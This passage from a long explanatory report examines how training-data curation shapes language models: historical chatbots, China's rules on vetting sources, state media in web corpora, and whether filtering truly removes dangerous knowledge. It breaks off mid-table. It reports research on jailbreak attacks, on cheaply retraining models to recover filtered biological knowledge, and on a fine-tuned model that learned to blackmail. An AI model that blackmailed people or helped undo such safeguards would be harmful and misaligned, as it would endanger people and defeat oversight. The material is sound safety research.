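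A historical model also doesn't represent the people of its time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study of how people respond to a conversation with a 1930 model, cautions against treating such a model as a person drawn from a past population. The historical record contains little evidence of everyday speech and marginalised groups, and each later step, from what archives preserve to what developers include, can add to the bias. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that casual users may ask a model what "Victorians thought" and believe the answer.

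### What modern fine-tuning adds

Any attitude in a historical chatbot might come from its post-training rather than from the old text it was pretrained on. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This kept out modern text, but etiquette manuals teach norms, so using them gave extra weight to one idea of good behaviour from the period.

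The next two stages used modern models. During preference training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well talkie's answers followed instructions, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier, smaller talkie wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists of popular websites, after this stage. Levine and colleagues then fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. If the chat version gives a mild answer about votes for women, the mildness could reflect the views of 1930 or Claude's influence.

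Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this with a rule about vocabulary. They accepted a response *y*, based on an old passage *p*, only if

every word of *y* is in *V*(*p*) ∪ *A*

where *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the passage and *A* is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". The rule keeps out modern vocabulary but not necessarily modern opinions. A passage arguing that women should not vote contains every word needed to argue that they should. Modern models also helped decide which responses to keep, and Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then reviewed.

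Fine-tuning can greatly change a historical model's answers. When Luo and colleagues asked about events before each model's cut-off, talkie's base version gave a correct date and some further information 2.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% for its chat version. TypewriterLM improved from 0.9% to 6.2% with the larger of its two fine-tuning sets. Much of this improvement probably comes from information that the base models had learned but couldn't produce as answers. Researchers could run the same before-and-after comparison on moral questions to estimate how much of an attitude comes from the corpus.

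The developers disagree about what to do with offensive output. The table includes Ranke-4B, which daily.dev describes as a family of models from the University of Zurich.

| Model | Training text | Cut-off | Response to offensive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 260 billion tokens, English | End of 1930 | Warns users |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 | Plans warnings and guardrails |
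| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | Five dates from 1913 to 1946 | Plans a "responsible access framework" |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 3.1 billion words, Polish | Before 1918 | Leaves it in, as evidence for historians |

*Wieszcz-XIX* argues that suppressing prejudice would make the models less useful for historical research. Guardrails would add more modern norms, so historians would need a version without guardrails. The argument doesn't apply to an assistant for the general public, whose users mostly want help rather than evidence about the past.

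### China's rules on sources

In China, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) introduced a test for whole sources. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The rule is now part of a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect in November 2025. It sets out three steps:

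1. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, the developer samples the text again and must not train on the source if the share exceeds 5%.
3. The developer filters all remaining text, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

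Under this procedure, developers judge whole sources, as they do in source-first curation, but they accept any source that passes, whether or not anyone thinks it valuable. A source can be a web domain, a company that supplies data or an existing dataset. If 6% of the posts on a support forum count as unhealthy, the developer should reject the entire forum, including its thread for a woman leaving a violent partner. If only 4% do, the developer accepts the forum and filters out those posts.

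The standard doesn't set a sample size for these source checks, and small samples are unreliable near the threshold. If 6% of a forum's posts are unhealthy, a random sample of 100 has about a 44% chance of containing five or fewer of them, which would let the forum pass. The forum has about a 19% chance of passing two independent checks. The standard does set sample sizes for the filtered text. An assessor should check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96% acceptable, then check a tenth of the data automatically and find at least 98% acceptable.

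An appendix lists 29 types of risk that count towards the 5%. Many of them, such as gender discrimination, ethnic hatred, pornography and invasion of privacy, would also concern a Western developer. Others are risks to the state, listed under "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". An article that embarrasses the government can therefore count against a website in the same way as racial abuse. For the keyword library, the appendix recommends at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination.

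TC260's 2024 document also prohibited training on information that the authorities had blocked. The training-data section of the 2025 standard doesn't repeat this ban. Under both documents, developers should use several sources for each language and combine foreign and domestic ones "reasonably", but neither document gives a ratio.

The standard recommends a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Developers therefore can't comply simply by keeping politics out of a model. They need it to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which gives them a reason to seek out approved text. How closely they follow the rules is uncertain. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the government can enforce the stricter measures, because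 Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

### Corpora with official backing

State bodies also supply text. The Cybersecurity Association of China released the first Chinese Internet Basic Corpus in December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. IT Home's *Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 Released* (2026), which relays the association's announcement, describes a fourth version of 120 gigabytes. The association built it with the national internet emergency centre and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, under the guidance of the government's internet regulator. Developers can get it after registering and verifying their identity.

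The announcement calls the data high-quality and trustworthy but doesn't explain what the association left out. The phrase "ideologically pure" in the title of Cowhig's (2026) English translation, *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, is the translator's own. Version 4.0 is too small to replace a scrape. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* describes an unrelated collection with 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages, more than 40 times as much text as Version 4.0.

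Official media are more open about their aims. Xinhuanet's *Xinhua Yudian Joins Partners to Build an Industrial Internet Corpus* (2026) describes Xinhua Yudian, the state news agency's political news assistant, as steered by "mainstream values" and says it helps users study and spread the Communist Party's theories. Xinhua says its corpus exceeds a trillion characters and that it has customers in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China. In December, People's Daily Online's *"People's Sources" Released* (2026) announced a project to make authoritative information machine-readable and get models to rely on it.

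Nobody appears to have trained matched models with and without the official screening, so its effect on values is unknown. Comparing finished Chinese and American chatbots couldn't isolate that effect, because the 2025 standard also covers safety training and the detection of harmful requests. Under the standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled output should also be free of all the listed risks. An evasive answer about a protest could come from any of these measures.

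### State media in ordinary scrapes

There is better evidence that state media influence models through ordinary web text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies, including searches of open corpora, pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. They split Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open multilingual web corpus, into five-word sequences and compared these with state-scripted news articles and text from a Communist Party study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page from the project, puts the matching share at 1.64%, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Because this method compares wording rather than web addresses, it can find official articles reprinted on other sites, which a blocklist of state outlets would miss.

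The chatbots tested gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports similar patterns across 37 countries. Models tended to favour governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues describe this cross-country result as correlational, since such countries differ in many other ways, and they studied China in detail to examine the cause.

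Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media supply up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer who scrapes everything in Uyghur will train on much official writing about a people whom the Chinese government has long treated as a security concern. Leaving out state media could remove almost a fifth of the already scarce text.

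### Who should choose?

Supporters of source-first curation can argue that, if every corpus favours some norms, people should at least be able to see who chose them. A list of sources is much easier to read than a classifier's weights, and outsiders can notice that a newspaper is missing and ask why. Communities can also help choose the corpus that describes them, as some did for BLOOM and as the archivists discussed earlier recommend. Zheng and Yang (2026) include openness, inclusiveness, co-creation and legitimacy among the qualities to look for in public AI corpora in China.

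Critics reply that a short list gives a few people power over what a model can learn, and that their blind spots become the model's. The Chinese case supports this criticism and also shows why publishing a rule isn't enough to make it legitimate. China publishes its 5% threshold and its list of risks, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic discloses about the harm filters for their latest models. It also invited comments on a 2024 draft of a related standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, which would require developers to record the web address of each page they collect. But someone who thinks the government is wrong about what harms the national image can't easily contest its judgement, because the criticism itself may count as harmful. The training-data section of the 2025 standard requires a channel for intellectual property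 complaints but not one for website owners who dispute an exclusion.

Filtering gives a few people similar power, usually with less scrutiny. They write the word list, label the classifier's examples and set the threshold. Filters remove some minorities' text at much higher rates, and the people whose writing disappears seldom find out. A developer who scrapes the web also accepts a balance of views that nobody chose. *CVC*, which presents a corpus of Chinese value rules, argues that current methods for evaluating and aligning models' values have a Western cultural bias. That is a reasonable argument for including more Chinese sources, but it doesn't justify excluding criticism of the Chinese government.

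A narrow corpus might make a model worse at serving people who disagree, which is the problem that research on pluralistic alignment addresses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. Suppose 60% of a country holds one view on a moral question, 30% a second and 10% a third, while the approved sources split 90%, 10% and 0%. Post-training could correct the balance between the first two views. It would have much more trouble with the third, because the model would have to learn from a small set of examples what its supporters believe and how they argue for it.

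The same reasoning counts against strict harm filters when many people find the third view offensive. A model that has never read a defence of empire will struggle to explain why so many people once supported it. A developer can include such a defence in the training data and still keep the assistant from endorsing it.

A narrow corpus does less harm when people can choose another model. Talkie's users know that they are talking to a model of 1930 and can use a modern one for advice. A national standard that applies the same list of forbidden views to every public chatbot removes much of that choice. A handful of private developers could have the same effect without any law if they all used similar filters and published none of them.

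## When filtering removes knowledge, is the knowledge gone or hidden?

A model trained without any defence of an unpopular view will explain that view badly, which is a drawback. When developers filter out dangerous technical material, though, they want the model to lack the knowledge. Whether that knowledge is gone or only hidden matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can train these models further and the developer can't recall them. A little extra training would bring hidden knowledge back.

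### Three tests of absence

A student who fails a chemistry exam may never have studied chemistry, or may have studied it long ago and need an evening's revision. The exam can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a single test of a language model. Researchers use three:

1. They ask direct questions about the topic. A model without the knowledge should score near chance, which is 25% on questions with four options.
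2. They train the model further on the topic and measure its relearning cost, the amount of training that restores the lost ability. If the knowledge is absent, this should be close to the cost of teaching it to a model that never had it.
3. They put the relevant facts in the prompt and check whether the model can use them.

A model can lack knowledge of a subject and still pass the open-book test by using the facts supplied, just as someone who never studied chemistry can often find an answer in a textbook. Passing therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden knowledge. A model that fails lacks some of the skills needed to make sense of the facts, or something is blocking those skills.

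To define the relearning cost, let *L*(*θ*, *n*) be the loss of a model *θ* on text about the topic after *n* tokens of further training. The relearning cost of a filtered model *θ*_f is the smallest *n* for which

*L*(*θ*_f, *n*) ≤ *L*(*θ*_u, 0)

where *θ*_u is a model that had the same training on unfiltered text. Some researchers use exam scores instead of loss, and the choice makes a large difference to the result.

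### Suppression after training

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared filtering with an unlearning method called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a chosen topic comes up. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered the model's score slightly more than filtering did.

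The researchers then trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their ability, so the knowledge must have been in them all along. The filtered models' scores didn't change. This is the clearest evidence that filtering and suppression have different effects inside a model.

Rathi and Radford found a similar contrast with RMU, another unlearning method, which pushes a model's internal activity on a topic towards a random direction. The RMU model relearned medical text much faster than a model trained with medical tokens removed, even though its initial loss on that text was three times as high, which alone would suggest that RMU was more thorough. Its loss fell steeply within a few steps of medical training, and it caught up with an unfiltered model after about a thirteenth as many tokens as the filtered model needed.

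### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in midtraining. The aim was to produce models that lacked certain specialised biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* measured this knowledge with a public set of exam questions that stands in for more dangerous material. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms.

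The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A milder version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier, which approved nearly half of them. The researchers accepted that the blocklist alone discarded a lot of text the classifier rated harmless, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They replaced the lost tokens by repeating some of the remaining text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

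A model could score 46% on the original exam, far above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. To make the exam measure knowledge instead, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored at chance. They showed no overall loss on tests outside biology, such as everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a story.

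The researchers measured relearning by training the models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods. But the researchers themselves call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount", and it is only about 0.06% of the models' original training. Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead researchers, therefore overstated the result when he said in a University of Oxford (2025) press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

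The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the methods worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

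A company that runs its own model might even want this limitation. It could connect the model to a specialist database for vetted scientists and withhold it from everyone else. *Deep Ignorance* claims durability only for the filtering of knowledge, and its researchers suspect that filtering affects dispositions differently.

The team also tried adding documents with false information about the subject in midtraining, hoping to make the true version harder to learn. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

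Anthropic's results were weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in coding, prose or general knowledge. Chance was 25%, so the share of above-chance performance that remained was

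(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed about a third of the measurable knowledge. The smaller effect may partly reflect a gentler filter, since the researchers chose a threshold that did no significant damage elsewhere. They did not test further training on the topic.

Choosing a classifier also proved hard. The researchers first tested six methods on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions on real training text, filtering slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. They also point out that labelling harmful text, as Korbak and colleagues did in conditional training, still teaches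 a model what the text contains.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their method requires labels for individual tokens, which would take people far too long to write.

They got the labels from a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, and kept about 600. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual, or if at least one responded at all and the token was next to a medical one. The second rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the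 last word is distinctly medical.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take a lot of compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and used it to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to software.

In one version of the method, the model sees the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. If *M* is the set of medical tokens, it minimises

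−Σ log P(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens), over all *t* not in *M*

In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model can't use it as context for later words.

Token filtering does less damage to other subjects than document filtering because most documents mix topics. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in an educational web corpus, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so dropping the documents would also discard the nonmedical half. It would also leave many medical tokens in the corpus, since about 77% of all documents contained some. In comparisons at many thresholds, token filtering could damage medical prediction as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology.

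The study's best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". It compares the computation that went into a filtered model, *C*_f, with the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly, *C*_u:

slowdown = *C*_f / *C*_u

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The gap grew with model size, because filtered models improved less at medicine than unfiltered models did as they got larger.

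Fairly modest differences in loss can produce such large slowdowns. An unfiltered model's loss falls roughly as *C*^(−*α*), where *C* is computation and *α* is a small constant. If filtering multiplies the loss by *R*, the slowdown is *R*^(1/*α*). If *α* is 0.1, a loss 2.4 times as high gives a slowdown of roughly 7,000, and a loss 1.4 times as high gives about 30.

The slowdown measures how little the model knows, as tested first. It does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. In the relearning test, the largest model trained with placeholders needed about nine times as many tokens as the one trained on filtered documents, a much smaller gap than that between the 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns.

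The qualitative results also suggest that the knowledge is gone. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model defined a cold as a lack of heat. Waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective by the compute measure, evidently because the models kept knowledge from the earlier, unfiltered text.

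A developer also needs to control how the model responds to questions on the missing topic, because a confident wrong answer about medicine could hurt someone. In the refusal experiment described earlier, models trained with placeholders still learned to refuse such questions. But these models can barely tell one medical field from another, so they can't easily follow different rules for each.

### Filtering a protein model

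The AI Security Institute later tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of sentences (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). These models learn by filling in missing parts of a sequence, much as RoBERTa fills in missing words. The researchers trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

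By the first test, filtering worked. The filtered models were worse at filling gaps in the excluded proteins, while their loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models' loss. The effect on the excluded proteins grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found for text. When the models predicted how changes to viral proteins would affect them, the correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 across the same range of filtered models. For other proteins, the two gains were almost identical.

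However, further training on the excluded proteins raised the largest filtered model to the unfiltered model's level for only $47 to $79 of rented computing time, and smaller models cost less. The training made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with their gain on the excluded ones.

The result matters in practice because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's parameters, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the model or the relevant data. Their tests measured performance on proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

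### Why the relearning costs differ

*Deep Ignorance* describes filtering as durable and the protein study describes it as not durable, but the costs they found for undoing it are similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longer retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable data. The descriptions differ because *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with post-training methods, which fail much sooner, while the protein study's standard was whether an ordinary person could afford to undo the filtering.

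Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that relearning filtered knowledge takes far less training for text than for proteins. After they removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, the model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one. A model trained with token filtering instead needed 230,000. The table compares the results for document filtering with those for proteins.

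| Filtered model | Measure of recovery | Further training | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 6.9 billion parameters | Exam questions | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Text, 1 billion parameters | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Proteins, 3 billion parameters | Loss on excluded proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% |

Tokens of text and protein aren't equivalent, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The first two rows differ by a factor of about 3,000 in tokens, probably in large part because they use different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning enough medicine to pass an exam. Also, the unfiltered model in the second row had learned medicine mainly from educational web pages, so a filtered model trained directly on papers had a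 fairly low target.

The type of model matters for a similar reason. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their protein models on the same gap-filling task they used to measure recovery. The text models in *Deep Ignorance* were tested less directly, because they had to use what they learned from scientific papers to answer exam questions correctly.

Size affects the price. A common approximation for the computation in a training run is

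*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If a model 100 times larger than the largest protein model needed the same number of tokens, relearning would cost up to about $8,000. Specialised scientific models are usually much smaller than leading chatbots, so they are also cheaper to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

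But data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Public databases already hold most relevant protein sequences and label them by category, so the protein study left out the cost of finding them. *Deep Ignorance* used an existing collection of papers, part of a set of data and exam questions that cost more than $200,000 to make. Its researchers expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble, though they say nobody knows how much effort an effective collection would take. If they are right, filtering protects best where the removed knowledge is also scarce outside the model.

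Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment complicates the use of relearning speed as a test of whether knowledge is gone. During pretraining on the filtered corpus, they inserted occasional steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The resulting model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. Yet it had been exposed to medical text during those steps, while the filtering-only model had not. Slow relearning can therefore result from training that obstructs learning as well as from missing knowledge.

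A model can also lack information and still relearn it quickly, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They dispute that missing information explains the durability reported in *Deep Ignorance*. So the strongest reason to think that filtered knowledge is gone is still that unrelated training doesn't bring it back.

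### Would choosing sources first work the same way?

If a filter and a source list produced the same corpus, they would produce equivalent models, because training doesn't depend on why a document is absent. Any difference in what the models know must come from differences in the text each method includes.

A filter tends to miss text that doesn't resemble the topic it targets. A list of approved sources also lets in whatever those sources mention in passing. These mentions could add up to a lot, because many ordinary educational pages contain some medical tokens. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through pages its developers had selected for being in English.

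The protein study comes closest to testing source-first curation. It excluded proteins mainly by database label, without judging how useful each sequence would be to the model, much as a curator leaves out a source. The models became worse at the excluded proteins but relearned them easily, so there is little reason to expect choosing sources to remove knowledge more durably than filtering does. Wider exclusions brought diminishing returns. In the model with 650 million parameters, excluding 4.8% of the database instead of 0.11% made the increase in loss only 1.6 times as large.

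Approved text may also contain enough for a model to work out some of what is missing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. In the protein study, further training on permitted proteins alone restored part of the lost performance on one test. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that some biological models may already contain signals relevant to the excluded subject. Filling gaps in a chosen corpus with machine-written text adds another risk, because the model that wrote the text may have learned the excluded subject.

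A source-first model might do worse on the open-book test than a filtered one. If its corpus had no biology, it might be unable to interpret a specialist abstract in the prompt. That would make the model harder to misuse but also less helpful to a biology student. *Deep Ignorance* avoided most of this loss of helpfulness by keeping the rest of the web data.

Nobody appears to have measured relearning in a language model trained on chosen sources. The Common Pile would suit such an experiment because it keeps its sources separate, and one is a large collection of medical papers. Researchers could train one model without that source and another on the whole corpus with a medical filter, keeping the amount of text equal. They could then test both on the same medical exams before and after further training.

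## Can filtering remove a disposition?

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was far harder to undo than post-training methods, yet the 4chan experiment and *Safety Pretraining* had found that filtering toxic or harmful text sometimes left models easier to attack. *Deep Ignorance* speculates that the results differ because precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can withhold, whereas toxicity and compliance with harmful requests need no precise knowledge and can develop from ordinary text. For example, a model that has never read a medical paper can't reliably give the right dose of a drug, but it can still insult someone.

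A filter leaves more unwanted text behind when that text is widespread. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus explain a laboratory procedure and 50 million express contempt for some group of people. A filter that catches 99% of each leaves 10 documents on the procedure and 500,000 contemptuous ones. A real filter would probably catch a smaller share of the contempt.

### Retesting the filtered models

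*Deep Ignorance* tested the hypothesis on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Both had learned to follow instructions. Each model was attacked in several ways and given 250 harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded whether it tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

In one attack, the team fine-tuned the models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. On average, the filtered models resisted this only slightly better than the unfiltered ones. Few-shot prompting, in which the attacker fills the start of the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, worked substantially better on the filtered models. Circuit breaking was an effective defence here, although it had suppressed biology knowledge only until further training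 restored it.

These results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. The models are small, and the team warns against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way. The filter may also have targeted the wrong text. A model that complies with a harmful request is mostly following instructions, as post-training taught it to do with any request, and the 3,900 examples only had to extend that habit to new subjects. A harm filter does not remove the habit, and developers would not want to remove it.

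### A dose-response test on images

*No Safe Dose* is the cleanest test of how the amount of bad training data affects output, though it concerns models that generate images. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model seven times, changing only the training images. A classifier had labelled 96,000 of their 7.94 million images unsafe, in categories such as nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. They removed these images for one model and duplicated them for others. Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts written to elicit unsafe images.

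| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Adversarial prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 1.2% | 0.1 million | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
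| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off, with little difference between 5% and 9.6%. Three other classifiers gave quite different absolute rates but the same overall pattern.

The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The second and last models in the table trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but these made up 1.2% of one corpus and 9.6% of the other, and the rates were 20.6% and 26.2%. However, every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smaller corpus saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. To separate the effect of proportion from that of repetition, the researchers trained another model on 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, so that it saw unsafe images about as many times as the 1.2% model did. Doubling the training time barely changed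 its rate, from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the proportion added 1.6 points. The number of images may still determine whether a model can learn a category at all, but the experiment couldn't show this because even the smallest corpus had about 1,200 unsafe images.

On safe prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, regardless of how many unsafe images it had trained on. This limits what the experiment can show about dispositions, because drawing a nude on request demonstrates ability, and these models had not been trained to refuse. The test therefore measured ability at least as much as inclination.

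The results varied by category. Nudity and sexual content rose closely with the unsafe share of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the seven models, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship. The researchers suggest that a model has to be trained on images of nudity to generate it, whereas hate depends on how a viewer interprets a scene. This is close to the distinction between knowledge and disposition. Weapons fit that distinction less well, because they appeared in the largest share of the unsafe images, 37.5%, but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that the original corpus added over the filtered one. A gun is as concrete as a naked body, but perhaps the model could learn about guns from images that the classifier labeled safe.

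### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The model trained with no unsafe images still produced them 16.6% of the time. The classifier may have missed some, so the researchers rebuilt the corpus and kept an image only if all four classifiers called it safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the images but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Switching from machine-generated images to real photographs from the web, filtered with the original classifier, raised the rate to 23.1%.

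Some of the remaining unsafe images came through the text encoder, a separately trained model that turns the prompt into numbers for the image model and that the filter had not been applied to. Replacing it with an encoder trained to weaken unsafe concepts cut the rate to 9.6%. But when the researchers kept the original encoder and removed the direction in its output that represented unsafe content, the rate didn't fall. They conclude by elimination that the image model itself can compose unsafe pictures from safe parts.

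Suppose a model has learned from one set of harmless photographs what a jeering football crowd looks like, and from another what a man in religious dress looks like. It can then draw the crowd jeering at the man. With *n* such elements, the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

so 1,000 elements give 499,500 pairs. A filter can delete every image that shows an objectionable pair. To stop the model from drawing one, though, the developer would have to delete all the images of one of its elements, and most of those are harmless.

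Language models can probably combine ideas from separate, harmless texts into something harmful. A model that has read complaints about rats in a kitchen and news reports about immigrants could describe immigrants as vermin. This may be one reason why phi-1.5, which was trained mostly on machine-written textbooks, still failed 34 of its toxicity prompts.

Composition can't supply a missing fact in the same way. A model with no knowledge of chemistry can write that a compound melts at 140 degrees because its training data contains many sentences of that form, but those sentences don't determine which number is right. A model can still compose an insult because an insult doesn't have to be correct. This difference seems to explain the hypothesis better than the number of documents alone.

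Later training also weakened the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The rate for the model trained without unsafe images rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, while the rates for the other models with large corpora rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The gap between the cleanest and most contaminated of these models narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on unrelated articles did not restore the filtered knowledge. The comparison is loose because fine-tuning may simply have made the image models more capable, which would raise every rate.

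Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical knowledge became more effective as models grew, but tripling the size of the image model left the benefit of filtering roughly unchanged, at 3.4 points compared with 4 for the smaller model.

### Deleting examples and replacing them

Filters can also fail on the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* examined two of the traits described earlier, blackmail and doubt that the year was 2026. A model learned both traits from Gemini's answers to 10,000 prompts, but not from OLMo's answers.

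The team looked for the prompts responsible. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers involved role-play, and in 734 one mentioned a date. The trained model blackmailed when the team used Gemini's answers for only the role-play prompts and OLMo's for the rest, but not when the team did the reverse. The answers to the date prompts determined in the same way whether the model doubted the year. However, deleting these prompts had almost no effect.

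A simplified calculation shows how replacement can work where deletion fails. Suppose each group of answers adds evidence for or against a trait, and the model shows the trait with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−*E*)

where *E* is the total evidence. Let Gemini's answers to the role-play prompts contribute 6 and its answers to the other prompts 4, and let OLMo's contribute the same amounts in the opposite direction.

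| Role-play prompts | Other prompts | Total evidence | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | 10 | Over 99% |
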